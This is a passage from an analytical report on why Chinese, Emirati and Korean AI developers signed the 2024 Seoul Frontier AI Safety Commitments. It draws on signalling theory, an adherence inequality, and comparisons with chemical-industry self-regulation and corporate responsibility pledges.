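# Why non-Western AI developers adopt Western-style safety commitments

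## The pledges and who signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI companies to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at the time, and four more had joined by February 2025. Seven of the twenty are non-Western developers, which here means only that they are based outside North America and Europe.

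These seven signed a text built on policies that US companies had written for themselves the year before, and some of them then did little to carry it out. In a December 2025 update to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve signatories that had published a safety framework, the document all signatories had promised. Only two of the twelve, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi, were non-Western. The signatories without a framework also included Western companies, such as Mistral of France and Inflection AI of the United States, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But the non-Western cases are harder to explain, because it is less obvious why these companies adopted a foreign template at all.

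### Where safety frameworks came from

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it does then. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous microbes, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach.

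A week later METR published a general recipe, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which ties safety measures to test results. If tests show that a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, for example, the developer needs security strong enough to stop anyone stealing the model's weights (its trained parameters). It also needs monitoring and restrictions that reliably keep users from getting that help, and if it cannot provide them it does not deploy the model, even internally. METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer stops only when tests find something dangerous. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

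Governments took up the idea within weeks. Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and its technology secretary had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all American or American-owned, did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government issued a menu of good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which discusses "responsible capability scaling" at length. OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul commitments to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

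A side-by-side reading bears this out. Each element of METR's recipe has a counterpart in the British menu and again in the Seoul text.

| Element | METR, September 2023 | UK government, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Procedures to catch early warning signs | Risk assessment before development and deployment | Paragraph I |
| Thresholds | Limits beyond which scaling is unsafe | Risk thresholds fixed in advance | Paragraph II |
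| Safeguards | Protections needed to contain the risk | Mitigations promised for each threshold | Paragraph III |
| Stopping | Readiness to pause | Preparations to pause | Paragraph IV |
| Oversight | Accountability to outsiders | Internal governance, external verification | Paragraphs VI to VIII |

The template has since changed. METR's archive *Published company policies* holds nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4 in 2026. In v3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. METR had anticipated this difficulty. Its 2023 guidance allowed for an escape clause under which a developer could continue because of the risks from its rivals' scaling, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Any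 comparison of a Chinese or Korean company with "the US standard" therefore has to specify the year.

### What the signatories promised

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the main commitments. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model comes to crossing one. They describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security for unreleased weights. In the fourth paragraph, they agree to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. This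 paragraph contains the strongest promise in the document: in extreme cases, a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

In the remaining paragraphs, companies pledge to invest in better risk assessment, assign staff and resources to the job, report publicly on how they implement the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play, if any. They also affirm a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses) and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated audio and images.

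The only commitment with a deadline was that each company publish its safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can check this by looking for the document, and it has become the usual test of whether a signatory kept its word.

Many of the other terms are loose. Companies set their own thresholds. They may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would harm them out of proportion to the public benefit, and they may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The text provides for no body to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. It also applies only to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Several signatories had no such model in 2024, so on a literal reading they had nothing to assess. The text does not explicitly exempt these companies from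 publishing a framework, though it may be unclear what theirs should contain.

Home governments also have a role. Companies are to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, the government of the country where they are headquartered. They are also to share with that government, as appropriate, details they cannot make public. The same text can therefore lead to quite different arrangements for Anthropic, whose home government is in Washington, and Zhipu, whose home government is in Beijing.

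### The seven non-Western signatories

Five of the seven signed in May 2024. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models that now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that it ranked third among China's providers of language models to businesses. Two signatories came from Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. They were G42, a technology group that builds AI models and data centres, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre that develops the Falcon language models. The two South Korean signatories were Naver, which runs the country's main search engine and trains its own language models, and Samsung Electronics, which makes phones and memory chips and builds AI models into its devices.

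MiniMax and 01.AI, both Chinese, joined on 7 February 2025 with the US companies Nvidia and Magic. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, described MiniMax as a developer of multimodal models, which handle more than text, and of chatbots that play characters. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a former executive of Google and Microsoft. The companies' frameworks were due at the Paris summit, which opened three days after they signed.

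The companies' statements at the signing do little to explain why they signed. In the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of aligning AI systems with human values, and Kiril Evtimov of G42 spoke of a future in which AI benefits all of humanity. Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute was more specific, reaffirming that the institute would open-source its language models. That is in some tension with the pledge, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) if someone discovers a danger after release.

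Many of the largest non-Western developers did not sign the Seoul commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, although those four signed a domestic Chinese pledge in December 2024. Singer reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not think the absences necessarily reflect a lack of interest. Tencent did not sign either, but it and Alibaba are both investors in Zhipu and MiniMax, which did. No Japanese or Indian company signed. The seven non-Western signatories are a small and uneven sample from three countries, and a reason that fits a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi may not fit a Beijing start-up.

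### How Western the text is

The commitments are Western in origin, but South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced them. Its president at the time, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired the leaders' session with the British prime minister, and its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, welcomed the commitments as a future best practice for the global industry. Naver and Samsung signed commitments that their own government had helped bring about, which makes their signatures less surprising than Zhipu's. China's government did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which governments adopted at the same summit, though it had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

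The mixed list of signatories is unusual. A later US pledge, the White House accord of 29 September 2026, has six signatories, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies all of them as US companies. Western developers also do not always follow the safety practices that the label "Western-style" suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three developers: xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France.

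### Signing and adhering

Developers can sign a pledge in a moment, but adhering to it takes three steps that differ in difficulty and in how visible they are to outsiders.

*Publishing* a framework is the easiest step to observe. Naver published one in 2024, before the Paris deadline, according to the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). METR found capability thresholds (stated levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards) in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in Naver's. That does not necessarily breach the pledge, which lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by the setting in which they deploy a model.

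*Testing* models is harder to verify, because the public sees the results only if the developer releases them, usually in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to mount cyberattacks but did not disclose the evaluations, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments or published a framework, which shows that a company can test its models without one. A company can also publish a framework and never apply it, and outsiders could not tell this from the document alone.

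Acting on the results is the step that takes money or time. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the capability thresholds in its policy. As a precaution, it switched on the safeguards of its third safety level, which better protect against theft of the weights and against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals. Cases like this are rare in the public record, partly because few models had come near a threshold by then. A company that has never faced this choice has shown little about what it would do.

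### Five explanations

There are five competing explanations for why non-Western developers sign, and how many of these steps we should expect a signatory to take depends on which is right. The promises may demand so little that a company needs no strong reason to make them. Signing may give a company legitimacy with foreign customers, investors and regulators, and so help it enter their markets. It may serve the company's home government, which can cite the signature in its diplomacy. It may be a written or unwritten condition for partnerships with US companies or for access to advanced chips, which US export controls restrict by requiring a licence for sales abroad. Finally, the people who run these companies may fear the risks that the text describes and want to reduce them.

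## Promises that cost little to make

The simplest explanation is that signing the Seoul commitments required almost nothing of a company, so even a small benefit, such as a line in a press release or an invitation to the next summit, was reason enough to sign. Its managers could sign without holding any particular view about AI risk or intending to keep the promises. On this account, Zhipu and G42 need no special explanation, because a US company in their position would have signed too.

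### What the wording leaves to the companies

The commitments are easy to sign because they are voluntary and loosely worded. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in eight paragraphs, qualifying testing before and during training, the use of internal and external test results, home governments' role in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with those governments. The text doesn't assign anyone else to decide what is appropriate, so in practice the company decides.

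Companies also assess their own compliance. Under the fourth paragraph, signatories continue with a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The strongest promise in the document, to build or release nothing in the extreme case, therefore depends on a threshold that the company chose and on its own measurement of the risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) treats this as a conflict of interest, since companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. The Seoul text provides for neither. Its eighth paragraph asks companies to explain only "how, if at all" outsiders take part, so a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

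Some of the wording does set requirements. Companies should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. On a plain reading, a framework without these elements does not meet the requirements, but nobody is responsible for pointing this out.

The governments that announced the Seoul pledge had reason to know that developers may not keep such promises. Four major developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, as Computer Weekly noted in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind an AI safety report published before the Seoul summit, welcomed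 the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor (2024).

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. It can still be informative, depending on whether the speaker gains by lying, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explained in *Cheap Talk*.

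In their example, a company called Rayco is hiring Sally. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco does not. Suppose an able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from a demanding job and 0 from an undemanding one, while a less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job, which would overwhelm her, and 1 from the undemanding one. Rayco also does best when the job fits her ability. Sally therefore tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her.

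If the demanding job instead pays better and performance in it is hard to monitor, a less able Sally would also get 2 from it, with the other payoffs unchanged. She will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco, knowing this, learns nothing from the claim. If Rayco thinks high and low ability are equally likely, it gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

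Signing a safety pledge doesn't seem to show whether a developer is careful. Careful and careless developers both have reason to sign, because both gain if governments and customers think they are careful. For example, Mistral signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit, yet the Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Mistral's leadership consistently downplays, and at times dismisses, the risks of frontier AI.

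Farrell and Rabin also describe a case, from work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the parties' interests partly coincide. Sally wants Rayco to think she is somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she cannot do. Rayco cannot rely on precise claims, because she would always exaggerate slightly. It can still rely on broad claims, because claiming the next category up would be a bigger exaggeration than she wants. The further apart the parties' interests are, the vaguer claims must be to remain credible. Developers and governments share some interests, since neither wants a disaster that investigators trace to a company's product. A loosely worded pledge may therefore convey a little information, though Mistral's case suggests that it does not convey much.

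There are two reasons not to dismiss the Seoul commitments altogether as cheap talk. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework, so that promise isn't cheap talk by Farrell's definition, which covers only statements that listeners cannot verify. People also lie less than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite bargaining experiments in which subjects who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested players, and infer that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

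### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act too expensive for a party that does not mean it. The standard model comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which applied it to education. Some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Schooling does not make anyone more productive in the example, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

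Less productive workers skip school if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers attend if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, for example, a less productive worker nets 0.5 by attending and 1 by skipping, while a more productive worker nets 1.25 by attending. The employer can then infer ability from schooling. This works only because schooling costs more productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

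Signing the Seoul commitments costs every company almost nothing, but publishing detailed test results costs some developers more than others. A developer that already runs the tests only has to write up the results, while one that doesn't must hire people and build the tests, or invent results and risk exposure. By Spence's logic, a system card with real results is better evidence about a developer than a signature, and probably better than a framework.

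The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to states, whose leaders want rivals and allies to believe their threats and commitments. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front, as they do when they mobilise troops. They can also tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down, typically the anger of voters who heard the threat. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he noted that real crises do not always fit this logic. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war.

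*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid at the outset, but the signaller can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs made a signal more credible than a free statement when the amounts were small. The other three kinds did so only when the cost was high.

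Each kind of costly signal has a counterpart in AI development. Computing power spent on safety tests is a sunk cost, and a safety team's payroll is an instalment cost. A deposit refunded after an audit would be a reducible cost, but the Seoul commitments include no such deposit. Signing is an attempt at tying hands, since a company promises in public and would be embarrassed if it broke its word. If Quek's results carry over from states to companies, a mild risk of embarrassment should persuade hardly anyone.

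### When a signatory keeps its word

Governments that ratify human rights treaties pose a similar puzzle, because enforcement is weak. The political scientist Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), separates sincere ratifiers, who value a treaty's content and expect to comply, from strategic ones, who hope for credit or a respite from criticism, at least in the short run. She also identifies governments that are committed in principle but fail to ratify. An observer cannot tell from ratification alone whether a government is sincere or strategic, but its later conduct may show which.

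Simmons finds that ratification improves rights practices on average, and that governments that ratify in the hope of facing little pressure to comply are not typical. The pressure comes mainly from inside the country, where courts and the people the treaty protects can use it to demand compliance. A promise that was easy to make can become a burden later if people use it this way. An AI company's staff, customers or local press could apply similar pressure, though a company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi probably faces less of it than one in San Francisco.

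These ideas fit into one inequality. A signatory keeps a promise when

**q × L + V > K**

Here q is the chance that someone notices a lapse, L is what the company loses if they do, V is the value the company puts on lower risk, and K is the cost of keeping the promise. If the company breaks the promise, it saves K but gives up V and faces an expected loss of q × L. The table applies the formula to three imaginary companies, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

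| Imaginary company | q | L | V | q × L + V | K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | 0.05 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 10 | Lapses |
| Chip licence depends on the promise | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Nobody is watching, but managers fear the risk | 0.05 | 40 | 12 | 14 | 10 | Keeps it |

The same numbers show why companies sign weak promises. After signing, a company that would not have done the promised thing anyway can keep the promise at a net cost of K − V or break it at an expected loss of q × L, and it will choose whichever is lower. For the unwatched company the lower figure is 2, so it will sign for any benefit above 2. The company with a chip licence at stake would have to keep its promise at a cost of 10, so it needs a benefit above 10 to sign. Tighter enforcement should therefore bring fewer signatures and better adherence, and a long list of signatories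 may be a sign that enforcement is weak.

The test applies to each promise separately because the terms differ. Suppose publishing a framework costs the unwatched company 1. Anyone can see whether the document exists, so q might be 0.9. The expected loss from not publishing is then 36, so the company publishes. It still skips the safety tests, which cost 10 and nobody can see. Now suppose withholding a finished model costs 200. Even the company with the chip licence would release it, since it stands to lose only 90, and the worried company would hold back only if its managers valued the avoided risk at more than 198.

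Each of the five explanations for signing changes a different part of the inequality, so each predicts a different pattern of kept and broken promises.

| Explanation | What it changes | Promises it predicts a signatory will keep |
|---|---|---|
| The promises cost little | Nothing on the left-hand side; only K matters | Those with a K close to zero |
| Legitimacy and market access | q, for whatever customers, investors and foreign regulators can see | Visible ones, such as publishing a framework |
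| The home government's diplomacy | L, through the government's displeasure | Those the government cites abroad, for as long as it cites them |
| A condition for chips or partnerships | q and L together | Those the supplier or licensing authority checks |
| Fear of the risks | V | Those that reduce risk most, seen or unseen |

Nobody can measure q, L or V directly, so the inequality can only rank cases and sort evidence. It also treats a company as a single decision-maker weighing costs and benefits, when its managers may have signed because their competitors did. The hardest problem is that several explanations predict the same conduct on promises that demand little and are easy to observe. Their predictions differ on promises that demand a lot and are hard to observe, where the public record is thinnest.

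### How a similar pledge fared in the chemical industry

Chemical companies did something similar in the 1990s. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and damaged the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

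The programme resembled the Seoul commitments in design. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels, so companies chose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for persistent violations, but had never done so by the time of the research.

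*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tests whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It uses the reports that US factories above a certain size must file with the government on their releases of listed toxic chemicals, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those predicted by its size and line of business, so that a large plant did not count as dirty merely for being large.

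Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly, by a small but statistically significant margin. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant, partly because that method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. They were confident that the programme had not helped members catch up, but cautious about saying it had held them back.

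The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led non-members to cut emissions by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to them. Another possibility is that members reported their emissions more fully at the start. They would then have looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy cuts left.

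Self-regulation seems to have worked better in the nuclear power industry. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, which competed less with one another, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Both q and L in the inequality were high.

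The industry responded to the research by saying that Responsible Care had since replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for Dartmouth's business school, King argued that successful programmes need impartial checks on compliance, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

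The comparison with AI is limited because nobody publishes an inventory of AI risk. King and Lenox could measure results because US law required factories to report them. Outsiders who study AI companies rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

### The record of Western AI companies

Western AI companies had made voluntary promises before Seoul. In July 2023 seven of them agreed with the White House on eight commitments, including testing by outsiders, protection of model weights and public reporting. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All sixteen have their headquarters in North America or Europe.

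Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

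The pattern across items is roughly what the inequality predicts for companies under little pressure. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The average for that commitment was 17%, according to the paper's abstract. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.)

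These scores measure disclosure, and the companies' conduct may have been better. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they did, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Other scores overstate the companies' performance. Fourteen companies got full marks on labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that generate either.

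The study also does not show how much the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. K was low for those companies from the start, and they may have promised little beyond what they were already doing.

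The non-Western signatories have a patchy record since Seoul, but US companies also fell short on an earlier pledge, even though most of them had strong reasons to please the government they made it to. It would therefore be a mistake to hold Zhipu or Naver to a standard of full adherence.

### The retreat from pause pledges

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to stop when the safeguards fall short. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges by the summer of 2026. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of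 its framework and that Meta had weakened its own commitments.

The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so it is not a neutral judge. Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers. The institute's lack of neutrality matters more for its grades than for the evidence that companies have retreated from their pledges, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of the documents.

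The companies changed their policies publicly, so q was close to 1 for this promise. They went ahead anyway, which suggests that L was small compared with K. The evidence on L supports this. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still ranked first in the institute's index.

Meanwhile, the promises had become harder to keep. A promise to pause at a dangerous threshold is easy to make while the threshold is far away. By mid-2026, the institute wrote, models had crossed thresholds that the companies themselves thought too consequential for release without strict limits. Pausing then would have meant losing ground to competitors when that ground was worth most. The companies rewrote their promises before they fell due, as the Seoul text allows.

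The original pledges may still have been sincere. A company that fears the risks may see little point in pausing alone, because its competitors would build the same models a few months later. Its V is then low for pausing alone and much higher for a joint pause. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. That position is consistent with a real collective-action problem, but also with cheap talk, since the condition is unlikely to be met soon and the statement requires nothing of them in the meantime.

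### What low cost leaves unexplained

The main objection to the low-cost explanation is that it shows only why developers did not refuse. If signing demanded almost nothing of them, nearly all should have signed, but most of China's large developers did not, even though the organisers had approached Chinese companies.

The ease of making these promises also doesn't explain their timing well. MiniMax and 01.AI could have signed just as easily in May 2024, but they waited until just before the Paris summit. Something about the occasion probably mattered to them, or to whoever invited them.

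Ease of signing also doesn't explain why a company would choose one text over another. The G7 countries had published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and a company could have written its own statement of principles even more easily, without thresholds or a deadline. The absent Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, so they were not opposed to voluntary promises in general.

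The chemical industry is again a useful comparison. In 1990, only about 130 of 1,500 companies belonged to Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also polluted more than their size and line of business would predict. These companies had the most to gain from a better reputation, or the most to hide. Even where breaking a promise carried no real penalty, the benefits of membership differed between companies and helped determine who joined.

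Zhipu signed the commitments and Alibaba did not, although both were offered the same wording, so the difference must lie in what each company expected to gain from signing or feared it would lose. Someone who thinks companies sign because the promises are easy to make can reply that signing was risky for the companies that stayed away. For example, a Chinese company might have worried about how Beijing would see a text launched by the British and South Korean governments. But that explains the decision by the government's attitude, and no longer by how easy the promise was to make.

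## Legitimacy and access to foreign markets

Zhipu may have signed the same safety commitments as Google and OpenAI to gain acceptance outside China. Alibaba is much better known and perhaps felt less need for this. Signing alongside these companies is a quick way for a developer that few foreigners have heard of to look serious. Companies sometimes copy recognised leaders because respectable companies in their field behave that way, even though nobody in particular has asked them to. At other times, they provide assurance because a customer, regulator or investor wants it before dealing with them.

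### Copying the leaders

Institutional isomorphism is sociologists' term for the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, describes three processes behind it. In coercive isomorphism, governments or other powerful organisations push those that depend on them towards the same form. In mimetic isomorphism, organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others that seem successful. In normative isomorphism, people with similar professional training bring similar ideas of good practice to different employers.

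AI companies are likely to imitate each other on safety because there is no settled way to measure whether a model is safe. A company without its own method can borrow Anthropic's, and critics will find it hard to blame the company for doing what the leaders do. Professional ties may matter too. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the founder of 01.AI once worked for Google and Microsoft. But a company that adopts a practice because the leaders have it can also be expected to drop the parts they drop, and Anthropic and its US rivals have been weakening their pause pledges.

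A company can copy a policy without following it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep their daily work separate from those structures, a practice known as decoupling. Lim (2012), in *The Global Expansion of Corporate Social Responsibility*, reserves "decoupling" for organisations that lack the money, staff or knowledge to do what they promised, and uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's term "organised hypocrisy" for those that could do it and choose not to. Training might help a developer of the first kind keep its promises, while one of the second kind would need pressure.

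Chinese developers have copied one another's openness more visibly than one another's safety frameworks. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models until June 2025, when the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) attribute such releases partly to competitive pressure from the success of other open models. They also report that researchers at these labs see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Open release can therefore earn a developer respect abroad without a safety pledge.

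### When customers check

The ISO 9000 standards describe how a company should manage the quality of what it makes. An outside auditor checks the company's procedures and issues a certificate, which can help a manufacturer win foreign customers. A company can hold the certificate and still ignore the procedures between audits.

Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, compared how ISO-certified companies in China implemented the standard. They distinguished substantive implementation, in which a company runs its business by the standard's procedures, from symbolic implementation, in which it has them mainly for show. They found that companies chose their level of compliance strategically, depending on their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, and what sanctions they expected from customers.

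Two of these factors affect the adherence inequality from the previous section. Customer monitoring raises q, the chance that someone notices a lapse, and expected sanctions raise L, the loss that follows. Both depend on customers' preferences, since a customer who does not care about a practice will not check for it or punish its absence.

AI developers that signed the Seoul commitments face less scrutiny than certified manufacturers did, because no auditor visits them and few of their customers have contracts that mention the pledge. If the manufacturers neglected a standard when their customers were not checking, AI developers have more room to do the same.

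### Responsibility pledges in 99 countries

Lim and Tsutsui (2011), in *Globalization and commitment in corporate social responsibility*, studied how companies' social responsibility pledges spread between countries. They examined the UN Global Compact, whose members endorse ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes detailed guidelines for companies' sustainability reports.

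Lim's dissertation describes the method, which uses data on 27 developed and 72 developing countries from 2000 to 2007. For each country, he measured basic commitment by the number of companies that had joined the Compact. He measured ceremonial commitment by the number of members that failed to file the progress report the Compact requires, and substantive commitment by the number of companies that reported under the more onerous guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative. France ranked first on the first two measures, with 472 members and 129 that did not file.

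To test whether trade spreads pledges, Lim measured how common membership was among each country's customers:

**Eᵢ = Σⱼ Mⱼ × (Xᵢⱼ / Xᵢ)**

Here Mⱼ is the number of Compact members in country j, Xᵢⱼ is what country i exports to country j, and Xᵢ is country i's total exports. Suppose a country sends 60% of its exports to a market with 400 members and 40% to a market with 50. Its score is 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 50 = 260. A country that sends 10% to the first market and 90% to the second scores 85. If customers pass on their expectations, companies in the higher-scoring country should be more eager to join. A matching measure for foreign investment replaces exports with the stock of investment from each country. Lim lagged both measures by a year so that they preceded the behaviour he was explaining.

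Lim and Tsutsui found that links to international non-governmental organisations encouraged companies to adopt the pledges, but the resulting commitment was ceremonial in developed countries and substantive in developing ones. In developing countries, trade influenced companies' behaviour more than investment did. Drawing on earlier work on ISO standards, Lim suggests in a dissertation that this is because a buyer in a short-term trade relationship cannot easily inspect a distant supplier and relies on signals such as a certificate, while a long-term investor screens a company before investing and monitors it afterwards. Lim told Sim, a writer for Singapore Management University, that companies probably use sustainability to show trading partners that they are responsible.

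The study's result fits the Seoul signatories poorly. Lim counted South Korea as developed, and China and the United Arab Emirates as developing, so extrapolating from the study would suggest that the Chinese and Emirati companies take their pledges more seriously than the Korean ones. By December 2025, one of the two Korean signatories had published a framework, compared with one of the five Chinese and Emirati signatories. Seven companies are too few to overturn a result about national averages, but they do not support extending it to AI. An exporter to France may lose orders if it neglects its pledge, but it is not clear that an AI developer would.

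### What Chinese developers have at stake abroad

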